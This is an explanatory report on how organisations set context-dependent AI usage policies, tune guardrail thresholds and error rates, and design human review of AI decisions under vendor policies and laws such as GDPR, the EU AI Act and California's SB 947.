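# AI usage policies that differ by context, and the limits of human review in large organisations

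## How an AI decision is governed and reviewed

An organisation that deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually has a usage policy, a document that sets out who may use the system, for what purposes and under what conditions. The content policy is the part that sorts inputs and outputs into allowed, restricted and blocked. Software applies most of these rules because a large deployment produces more output than its staff could read, but many policies and some laws require a person to review certain AI decisions. An "AI decision" is any output or action of an AI system that takes effect unless someone stops it, such as a reply to a customer, a refusal, the denial of an insurance claim or a command that the system runs on a computer.

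Many organisations keep several AI usage policies because the right rule depends on the task, the users, the data, the legal setting and the consequences of an error. In its guidance for developers, Google gives the example that an application suggesting family activities might ban violent content altogether, while one summarising science fiction stories might allow it because violence is part of the genre.

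### One message to a bank's assistant

Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant whether to move £20,000 from a savings account into the bank's bond fund. The assistant runs on an outside developer's language model, so the developer's rules apply first. If the developer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the relevant rules are in its *Usage Policy* (the version that the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026). The policy classes personalised recommendations to buy, sell or hold specific investment products as high-risk. A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches a customer who might rely on it, and the bank must tell the customer that AI produced it. General information is exempt, so the assistant may explain how bond funds work without human review, as long as it does not apply the explanation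 to this customer's circumstances.

The bank then adds its own policy. It knows which licences it holds and which of its staff may give advice, and it may well decide that the assistant should not discuss investments at all. A bank can be stricter than the developer, but it needs the developer's agreement to be more lenient. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, allow case-by-case exceptions for specific partners.

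Next, someone has to turn the bank's sentence about investments into a guardrail, which is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions against a policy and can block them. *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses almost the same example. The bank names a topic ("Investment Advice"), defines it in up to 200 characters and can add up to five sample phrases. The guardrail can check both the customer's message and the model's reply against that definition. If either matches, the guardrail substitutes a standard refusal or only records the match, depending on the setting.

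Anthropic's rule depends on the difference between information and personal advice, and some of that difference is lost at this step because a 200-character topic definition has little room for it. AWS also advises against writing exceptions into the definition, so the bank cannot easily add "except general education". One of AWS's sample phrases for the topic is a question about whether stocks are a better investment than bonds. Anthropic's rule would not require a reviewer for a general answer to that question, but the bank's guardrail would aim to block it.

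Guardrails commonly grade a text and compare the grade with a threshold. Microsoft grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity, from safe to high, and lets the customer choose the level at which flagging begins. With the threshold at "low", the filter flags mild material and everything worse, while at "high" it flags only the most severe. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar scale, but it measures confidence that a text belongs to a harmful category. A filter may be nearly certain about a mild insult and quite unsure about a veiled threat, so an organisation that sets a threshold needs to know whether it applies to severity or confidence.

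The bank then releases the draft reply, blocks it, or escalates it to a person or a more careful check. An adviser who receives an escalated draft approves, rewrites or rejects it. The AWS topic setting only blocks and detects, so a bank that wants escalation has to build the route to the adviser itself, perhaps using detection as the trigger. Anthropic also checks the same traffic against its own policy, using real-time safeguards and monitoring, and may suspend a customer it suspects of breaking that policy.

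### Counting the errors

The guardrail will sometimes stop acceptable messages and sometimes miss harmful ones, wherever the bank sets its threshold. The invented figures below describe 1,000 messages, of which 20 are harmful, meaning they break the policy.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful messages | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable messages | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All messages | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

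The base rate is the share of messages that are harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the guardrail flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful messages that it lets through, here 2 of 20, or 10%. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

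Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is the figure that most often surprises people. If a guardrail catches nine in ten harmful messages and wrongly flags one in twenty acceptable ones, nearly three quarters of its flags are mistakes, because acceptable messages outnumber harmful ones by 49 to one. If harmful messages fell from 2% to 0.2% of the total and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 3.5%. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples will therefore show much higher precision than the guardrail achieves in use.

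Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A more sensitive setting might catch 19 of the 20 harmful messages and flag 98 acceptable ones, which would raise recall to 95% and lower precision to 16%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed message does and who has to read the flagged messages.

The rates in the table can also be calculated only if somebody knows which 20 messages are harmful. Google warns that badly defined policies lead human raters to disagree, in which case every rate depends on whose interpretation of the policy was used to label the messages. The same measures apply to human reviewers, so an adviser who approves an unsuitable recommendation has produced a false negative, just as the software would have.

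### When the system acts

The bank's assistant only produces text, whereas an AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, such as searching a database, editing a file or making a payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but that definitions share some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal the user has set. The guide distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to proceed). An agent that can only read records may have a lot of autonomy and still do limited damage.

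Suppose now that the customer asks an agent to carry out the move into the bond fund. The agent looks up the balance, retrieves the fund's terms, fills in an order, places it and sends a confirmation. The customer made one request, but each step is a separate AI decision, and some cannot be undone. A longer job, such as fixing a bug in a large program, can take hundreds of actions. Any of them may need approval, and an action may be harmful even if its text looks innocuous. Microsoft's guardrails therefore include a check for tool calls that do not match what the user asked for. Developers' policies also cover agents' actions. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT Agent forbid automated credit decisions without human involvement and forbid automating stock trades.

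The designer's choice of checkpoints determines how many of these actions go to a person for approval. Claude Code, a programming agent, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this means a lot of clicking and leads to approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. CodeBuddy, a Tencent coding agent that IMDA describes as a case study, asks less often. Reading a file needs no approval, permission to edit files lasts for the session, and permission for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for that project or command. One click then covers many later actions that nobody has seen, although CodeBuddy can require new approval when a later command looks suspicious.

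A third arrangement is in use at Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC. Agents read clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents, draft a memo on the source of their wealth, and carry out checks, but have no authority to make decisions. Staff check the work at critical points, including after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and must approve the final memo. This keeps the number of approvals low, but a reviewer who does not go back to the documents will miss an error made early in the process.

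### Three forms of human review

In human review, a person examines an AI decision and has the power to change it. Such review takes three forms, which differ in when the person becomes involved.

Prior review takes place before a decision takes effect, as when the adviser reads the draft on the bond fund or a programmer approves a command. Companies often call this "human-in-the-loop". TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that people at the IT services company Cognizant must sign off transactions that an AI agent initiates, under criteria such as legal review, regulation and ethics. Only prior review can prevent a harm with certainty, provided the reviewer notices it, but everything after the review has to wait.

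Retrospective review examines decisions that have already taken effect. It does not delay decisions, and the reviewer can check a sample instead of every case. Some errors will have caused harm before the review, so the method suits decisions that an organisation can reverse.

Under supervision, often labelled "human-on-the-loop", a person watches the system work and can interrupt it. Anthropic requires supervision when its models control hazardous equipment, so a qualified person must be able to observe the machine and stop it at any time. Experienced users of coding agents also seem to end up supervising them this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something looked unusual. This is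 consistent with attentive supervision, but a count of interruptions cannot show how many bad actions went unnoticed.

Organisations mix the three. Dayos, an automation company also described by IMDA, scored each type of internal IT request on how severe an error would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether human review was feasible. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The published account attributes $121,000 a year in licence savings to the change but gives no error rates. It is therefore evidence that such a scheme is workable, but not that Dayos put each type of request in the right group.

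None of the three forms achieves much if the reviewer is not in a position to object. Dan Leiva, an AI consultant, told TechTarget that "human-in-the-loop" is meaningless in companies that do not give a named person the authority to stop a decision without penalty. The wording of policies also matters. Anthropic's rule on financial advice specifies when the review happens and what powers the reviewer has. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars certain harmful automated decisions in finance and other fields "without human supervision", and an organisation could plausibly decide that watching a dashboard counts as supervision.

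### Two questions and a shared queue

For any AI decision, one can ask whose rule applies and who checks that the system applied it. Organisations tend to give the first question to lawyers and policy staff and the second to operations, but the answers affect each other. The bank's investment policy sends draft advice to a person, its credit policy sends loan refusals, and its policy for agents sends large payments. Each rule may be sensible, but each adds to the same queue. A new policy does not increase review capacity, which is the number of decisions the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time, and the number of AI decisions can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. A shortage of reviewers also changes what the rules require. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is "impractical at scale" and recommends approval only at significant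 checkpoints.

The evidence on both questions comes in several kinds, each with different limits. Policies and laws show what an organisation must do or has promised to do, but not whether it does it. Benchmark tests measure a guardrail's errors on a fixed set of labelled examples, whereas live traffic has a different base rate and includes users who are trying to get past the filter. Calculations can estimate the size of a review queue from case volumes and reading speeds, but they are only as good as those inputs. Experiments can isolate why reviewers miss errors, usually with simpler tasks and lower stakes than the reviewers' jobs involve. Records of deployed systems capture real work but are often ambiguous. When reviewers almost never overrule a system, the system may be nearly always right, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Trials can use the same data to compare methods for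 choosing which cases a person sees, though the ranking may not hold in another organisation. Developers who evaluate automated reviewers, which are models that approve or deny an agent's actions in a person's place, can draw on usage data that outsiders rarely see, but they are also judging their own product.

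## Policies and laws: why rules differ by use, and where a person is required

Social media companies had to choose between one policy and several long before AI developers did. Facebook, the largest of them, applies a single set of community standards worldwide. Two people who post the same picture should get the same treatment whichever moderator handles it, and the company can train all its moderators from the same document. Auditing is also simpler, because anyone checking a decision does not first have to work out which policy applied.

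These advantages matter more as volume grows. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) quotes a description of Twitter's traffic in which a one-in-a-million event happens 500 times a day. No company can call a meeting of senior staff about each one. The moderators who handle them often have only seconds per decision and must remember complicated rules that change frequently. A separate rulebook for every country or community would make their job harder.

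For *Content or Context Moderation?* (2018), Robyn Caplan interviewed representatives of ten platforms. She found that smaller companies often took an "artisanal" approach, with a small in-house team discussing difficult cases one by one. Sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia relied on volunteers to set and enforce most of the rules. Facebook and YouTube took an "industrial" approach, in which policy staff wrote the rules and a much larger workforce, mostly elsewhere, applied them. This made decisions more consistent but left little room to consider the circumstances of a particular post. Caplan cautioned that Facebook, which dominates public discussion of moderation, is a rare type of organisation.

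Most organisations that deploy AI also differ from Facebook. A hospital or a bank knows who its users are and what they are trying to do, but like a global platform, it has a large volume of decisions to make. Seering (2020), in *Reconsidering Community Self Moderation*, thought that large platforms could not realistically examine every post in enough depth to take account of local culture, and doubted that they would soon learn to. Guardrails that process a written policy along with each message are an attempt to do this with software (the next section covers how well they work). If they are reliable, the argument that staff can only remember one rulebook becomes much weaker, but the arguments about fairness and auditing remain.

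### One threshold for two services

A simple calculation shows why a single rule can be wrong even when everyone agrees on what is harmful. Suppose a guardrail estimates the probability, p, that releasing a reply would do harm, and its scores are calibrated, so that 30% of the replies it scores at 0.3 are harmful. Let C_FP be the loss from a wrong block (a false positive) and C_FN the loss from a wrong release (a false negative).

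Blocking a reply is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Releasing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an organisation does not need to express either of them in pounds.

In a homework tool for children, a wrong block means the pupil has to rephrase the question or ask a teacher, and we can score that harm as 1. A wrong release might show a ten-year-old instructions for self-harm, and we can score that as 9. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. In a toxicology reference for hospital staff, a wrong block could delay treatment, because a doctor treating an overdose needs to know which doses are lethal, so we can score it as 4. A wrong release scores 1, because the readers are trained and could find most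 of the material in a textbook. The threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

The costs are invented, but they lead the two services to opposite decisions on a reply with the same score of 0.3:

| Service | Expected cost of blocking | Expected cost of releasing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Homework tool | 0.7 | 2.7 | Block |
| Toxicology reference | 2.8 | 0.3 | Release |

A company that uses one threshold for both tools will make avoidable errors in at least one of them. If it compromises on 0.5, the homework tool releases the reply in the table, which adds 2.0 to the expected loss. The toxicology reference also blocks replies scored at 0.6, for an expected loss 1.0 higher than if it released them. If the company uses the strict threshold of 0.1 everywhere, the homework tool works as intended, but doctors lose every reply scored between 0.1 and 0.8.

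The formula depends on calibration, and a guardrail calibrated for one service may not be calibrated for another. Suppose its developer calibrated it on a test set in which half the examples were harmful. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 that a reply is harmful. If only 2% of the homework tool's replies are harmful, acceptable replies outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. Provided the harmful and acceptable replies otherwise resemble those in the test set, the odds fall to 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%. That is below even the homework tool's strict threshold, so the tool should release a reply with a score of 0.8. An organisation that copies a threshold from one deployment to another therefore needs to check the base rate of harmful replies as well as how serious each kind of error would be.

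Nobody can really measure whether a wrong release is nine times as bad as a wrong block. The calculation is still useful because it makes the assumption visible. A hospital that sets its threshold at 0.8 treats a wrong block as four times as bad as a wrong release, and its clinicians can say whether they agree.

### When the definition of harm differs

In other cases no choice of threshold helps, because the two contexts differ in what counts as harm. Sounil Yu, a co-founder of the security company Knostic, gives an example in *One-size-fits-all AI guardrails do not work in the enterprise*. A human resources manager and an analyst of HR software both ask an assistant to summarise six months of staff absences, and both have access to the records system. The manager should see that medical leave has risen in one region and that stress is the most common cause. The analyst should see only the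 overall trend. A paragraph about stress-related leave is a proper answer for the manager but a privacy breach if shown to the analyst, and a guardrail that examines only the text will give it the same score in both cases.

Yu proposes "persona-based access controls", which are rules about what a person in a given role should be allowed to learn, as distinct from which files that person can open. His company has a commercial interest in the problem, and he offers illustrations rather than measurements. Regardless of his product, though, an organisation in this position needs separate definitions of harm, and the guardrail needs reliable information about who is asking.

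According to the law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), Anthropic's previous policy prohibited all personalised targeting of voters or campaigns, even by non-profit organisations that wanted to produce voter information in different languages. The new policy drops the blanket ban but still prohibits deceiving voters. This rule is probably better, but it is harder to enforce, because a guardrail can detect a message tailored to a group of voters much more easily than an intention to mislead them.

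### OpenAI's move from approval to general rules

OpenAI began by deciding on almost every use separately. The changelog of its usage policies lists "detailed case-by-case requirements" in March 2021 for applications built on its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. By March 2022 it called the process App Review. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application. In November, about 20 months after the case-by-case entry, it stopped requiring them to register applications at all and said it would look for violations afterwards, using a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. Workload seems a likely reason for the change, but OpenAI does not give one.

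OpenAI has since changed its mind more than once about how much its rules should differ by use. In February 2023 it merged its use-case and content policies into one set, while adding detail on high-risk industries. In January 2024 it added more guidance for particular services. In October 2025 it returned to a "universal set" across all its products. The next version, effective on 20 November 2026, keeps the single set but adds more detail on what still needs individual approval. Before granting a partner an exception, OpenAI considers the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments on compliance. The exception applies only to that partner, that use and those conditions. Some of the case-by-case review of 2021 therefore remains, but only for customers who want to do something the general rules forbid.

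The new version also changes the rule on human review. The October 2025 text prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI now refers to high-stakes actions, including transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The change matters most for agents, because an agent that submits someone's immigration form has arguably not decided anything but has taken a step with serious consequences. The rule covers 12 areas, including housing, credit, medicine and migration. It does not define review, so customers have to work out who should do it, what that person should read and whether a single click would be enough.

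### Anthropic's extra requirements

Anthropic also moved towards a common set of rules in 2024, when *Updating our Usage Policy* merged separate lists of prohibited uses and prohibited business cases into "Universal Usage Standards" for businesses and individuals alike. Anthropic places additional requirements on high-risk uses. In August 2025, its *Usage policy update* limited these requirements to output that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. The policy effective on 12 November 2026 removes that limit, so an employer that uses Claude internally to rank job applicants or set shifts has to comply even if no applicant or worker sees the output.

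Because of these requirements, the bank's investment advice in the previous section went to a qualified person. Anthropic defines such a person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and with a licence if the law requires one for the activity. That person remains responsible for whether the result is accurate and appropriate. Anthropic's wording is considerably more specific than OpenAI's, but it leaves open how long a review should take and how many one person can do in a day.

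Where the law exempts full approvals from prior human review, an insurer may pay a claim in full on the model's recommendation, and an agency may grant a benefit. The exemption does not cover partial payments or approvals with conditions. The reasoning resembles the cost calculation above, but from the individual's side. A wrong refusal may leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong payment mainly costs the insurer money. The exemption could also greatly shorten the review queue. If an insurer pays nine claims in ten in full, its reviewers need to see only one in ten. The insurer will then have to look for wrongly paid claims another way, such as by auditing a sample.

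A less obvious exemption covers internal research, summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. Suppose a claims officer reads Claude's two-page summary of a 300-page medical file and then refuses the claim. The officer made the decision, so the requirements may not apply, but if the summary left out a decisive test result, the model effectively determined the outcome. It would be hard to write a rule that covered this case without also covering most ordinary office use of AI.

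Anthropic prohibits some uses of Claude no matter how carefully a person reviews the output. Its universal standards prohibit using Claude to make or even suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence.

### Fixed rules, defaults and access tiers

The two companies' documents have a similar structure. Some prohibitions are fixed for everybody, other rules are defaults that a customer can adjust, and an order of precedence settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets out that order in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's own instructions rank above those of the developer who builds an application, and the developer's rank above the user's. If the developer of the homework tool tells the model to avoid discussing drugs, a pupil cannot override that by asking the model to ignore it. The developer of the toxicology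 reference can tell the same model that its users are clinicians and allow franker answers about doses, but cannot authorise help with a chemical weapon, because that prohibition is fixed.

Developers also vary safeguards by customer. People whose legitimate work triggers Anthropic's real-time safeguards can apply for adjusted ones through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would have the model's full cybersecurity capabilities.

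Access tiers fit the threshold calculation quite well. A request for code that exploits a software flaw is less likely to be malicious if it comes from a security company whose identity the developer has checked. Refusing it would also do more harm, since the company may need the code to test a client's defences. Both are reasons to provide the code. However, the benefit depends on the quality of the check, and anyone who steals a verified customer's account also gets its weaker safeguards.

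### Conflicts, outdated copies and disputed exceptions

An organisation that uses models from more than one developer will face conflicting rules. An insurer that automatically pays simple claims in full complies with Anthropic's policy on human review, which exempts favourable decisions. OpenAI's policy has no such exemption, and paying a claim is arguably a high-stakes action in insurance. A police force could seek OpenAI's approval for a use that Anthropic prohibits outright. An organisation can follow the stricter rule in every case, which is simple but brings back the problems of a single policy. Otherwise it must track which model handled each task.

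A company may also be responsible for other people's conduct. Marks & Clerk note that a company with a customer-facing chatbot built on Claude could be exposed by what its users do, and suggest that it check whether its terms of use cover conduct that Anthropic prohibits. If those terms repeat Anthropic's rules, the company has to update them when the rules change.

Keeping up with policy changes takes work. Anthropic announced its latest changes on 8 October 2026 and gave customers until 12 November. OpenAI announced its own on 21 October, and its *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026) keeps the previous version in force until 20 November. For eight days, therefore, a company using both was working under Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's old one. Outdated copies add to the confusion. The data company Databricks hosts OpenAI's October 2025 text in its documentation, with the older wording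 about high-stakes decisions. A customer that based its guardrail on that copy might not send an agent's form submissions to a person. An auditor examining a past decision also needs to know which version applied on that date, a step that a single, stable policy would make unnecessary.

The most serious disputes have been about who may grant an exception. Anthropic says it may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if, in its judgment, the contract and safeguards adequately limit the potential harm. The US Department of Defense did not accept that the decision was Anthropic's to make. ConductAtlas (2026) records that on 27 February 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, after it refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the tracker, the practical effect on federal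 purchasing depends on how officials apply the designation. Still, refusing a government customer an exception may be expensive for a developer, even when the contract gives it the right to refuse.

OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security and law enforcement uses. Every such customer must also meet some conditions, including human judgment over high-stakes decisions such as the use of force. This makes the procedure clearer, but OpenAI would face the same difficulty if a government insisted on an exception it did not want to give.

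### Laws that require a person

Unlike a statute, a usage policy can change with a few weeks' notice, and the developer can waive parts of it for favoured customers. Several laws now require human involvement in automated decisions, but they differ considerably in when they require it and what counts as involvement.

**Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)**, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. When the basis is contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The law therefore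 allows human review to happen after the decision in many situations, and organisations need to provide it only to people who ask.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an organisation might escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection regulators said that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant credit. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if one of the lender's employees is involved at the end of the process.

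Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

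Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output, so supervising a running system can be enough. Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is an exception. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows national or EU law to relax this for policing and border control. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

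**The EU's Digital Services Act** requires online platforms to decide users' complaints about moderation decisions under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means (Article 20(6)). A platform can still remove the original post automatically. Staff therefore need to attend only to cases where a user complains, which is far more manageable than reviewing every removal, but users who don't know how to complain, or don't bother, get no review. "Under the supervision of" is also a fairly loose standard, which may allow one employee to oversee a large number of complaints that software has already analysed.

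**California's SB 947**, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is the newest of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

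National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that analyses timecards and reports that a worker is chronically absent. The reviewer opens the worker's file and finds that the worker was on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the software's finding as a basis for dismissal. A reviewer who looked only at the finding would have had no reason to object to it. SB 947 goes further than a requirement for "meaningful" review because it requires the reviewer to check evidence and sets a consequence if the finding fails that check.

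The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact about it. The labor commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, although one of the legal summaries gives 1 January, when other California employment laws from the same session take effect.

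The main weakness of SB 947 is that it does not define "primarily relies". An employer can claim that a productivity score was one of several considerations, in which case it would not have to corroborate the score or notify the worker. National Law Review expects litigation over the term. The law is also narrower than the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. The earlier bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and would have protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom called the bill's restrictions "overly broad" and objected to notification duties for businesses using innocuous tools. A California employer that screens job applicants with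 Claude must therefore provide human review under Anthropic's policy, but not under SB 947.

California also has separate rules for medicine. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* links AB 3030, which took effect in 2025, to the developers' own rules on professional advice. AB 3030 requires clinics to tell patients when AI has generated a message containing clinical information, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. This exemption gives a busy clinic some incentive to record a review whether or not anybody read the message carefully.

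All these laws address the reviewer's competence, authority or evidence to some extent. None of the European provisions sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum caseload, and the published accounts of SB 947 do not mention either. An organisation could appoint qualified people with full authority to overrule the system and then give each of them 400 cases a day. Regulators might well conclude that such review was not meaningful, but they would have to investigate the working conditions first.

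### Do these rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, a specialist in algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requirements of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which he revised in 2022, he surveyed 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, while others stress officials' discretion to overrule the system or call for "meaningful" human input. They all assume that people are able to oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the research does not support this. (A later section covers the experiments on what reviewers miss.)

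His second argument follows from the first. If reviewers cannot do what the policy asks of them, the policy still makes the system look safe. An agency that faces criticism of a flawed algorithm can reply that an official always makes the final decision, and the company that sold it can say that its product only gives advice. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on an official who had little chance of preventing it. On this view the requirement protects the agency and the vendor more than the public, and it may allow the government to adopt systems that it would otherwise have had to reject. Green has also pointed to the conditions in which reviewers work. "Oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule", he said in Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

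The objection seems strongest against rules that depend on the word "solely", because adding one inattentive employee may be enough to satisfy them. It is weaker against the AI Act, which requires more than human oversight. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, meet standards for data and accuracy, and keep logs, so a reviewer's presence does not excuse an inaccurate system.

Defenders of human review can also point out that a person may know, or be able to find out, something missing from the system's data. The worker on protected leave needed someone to open a personnel file, and a more accurate timecard model would not necessarily have helped. People who lose a job or a benefit may also reasonably want to explain themselves to somebody who can change the decision. Removing the requirement for human review would take away that opportunity without making any algorithm more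 reliable. These arguments are persuasive for contested individual cases, but they do much less to justify relying on a person to catch errors in thousands of routine ones.

Green wants to move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it through a democratic process. This has an advantage for large organisations because the work grows with the number of systems, not the number of decisions. But an AI model may change several times a year, and it is unclear how often an agency would have to repeat these steps.

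It is also unclear who would give approval in a private company. Green's survey and his remedy both concern governments, which answer to voters, whereas a bank or an employer has no equivalent public process. The demand for evidence would be easier to apply to companies. A regulator could ask an employer covered by SB 947 how often its reviewers fail to corroborate the software's output, and could test the reviewers with cases that contain known errors. A very low rate of disagreement would not be conclusive by itself, but combined with the test results it would give some indication of whether reviewers were checking the evidence or only approving the score.

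## Benchmark tests: can software apply a policy it has just been given?

Until a few years ago, an organisation that wanted a guardrail for its own policy had to train one. Staff wrote the policy, raters used it to label thousands of examples, and a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) learned to reproduce the labels. Such a classifier scores messages without being given the policy, so when the policy changes, someone has to relabel the affected examples and train it again. An organisation with ten policies needs ten classifiers, or has to accept whatever categories a developer built in.

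The newer method uses a run-time policy, a written policy that a model receives with each item it judges. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to do this with two models that anyone can download and run. The customer's software puts the policy in one message and the item in another, and the customer changes a rule by editing the policy text. The guide recommends four parts for the policy: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and four to six short borderline examples. The model can return only a 0 or 1, or it can add the number of the broken rule and a sentence or two of explanation.

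OpenAI suggests 400 to 600 tokens as the best length for a policy. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 300 to 450 words of English. The bank in the first section, which had 200 characters for its topic definition, would have room for an exception covering general education. Large platforms need far more space. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. Meta's policy would be about 35,000 tokens long, but in its guide OpenAI promises reasonable output only up to about 10,000. A platform of that size would have to shorten its policy, or divide it and decide which part to use for each item.

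### One photograph under two policies

Suppose two services receive the same photograph from a health leaflet, which shows a woman's bare chest to explain how to check for lumps. One service teaches medical students and the other is for families. Their policies could come from PolicyShiftBench, a test that Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built around such pairs:

| Policy | Rule on nudity | Facts about the photograph | Correct answer |
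|---|---|---|---|
| Medical education | Allow only in a medical or educational context | Nudity, medical context | Pass |
| Family-safe | Block always | Nudity, medical context | Block |

A classifier with a fixed idea of nudity can be right for only one of the two services.

Three AI models described each image using simple facts like those in the table, and a majority vote settled any differences. A program then applied each policy's rule to the facts to produce the correct answers. The test has 2,000 questions about 265 images. For 262 of the images, the correct answer is "block" under some policies and "pass" under others.

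Ordinary scores can make a model that ignores the policy look respectable. Researchers often combine precision and recall in a single figure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If half the correct answers are "block", a model that blocks everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. Song and colleagues therefore added a Policy Shift Score, which uses pairs of questions about the same image whose correct answers are opposite. It counts a pair only when the model gets both questions right, so a model that blocks everything scores zero.

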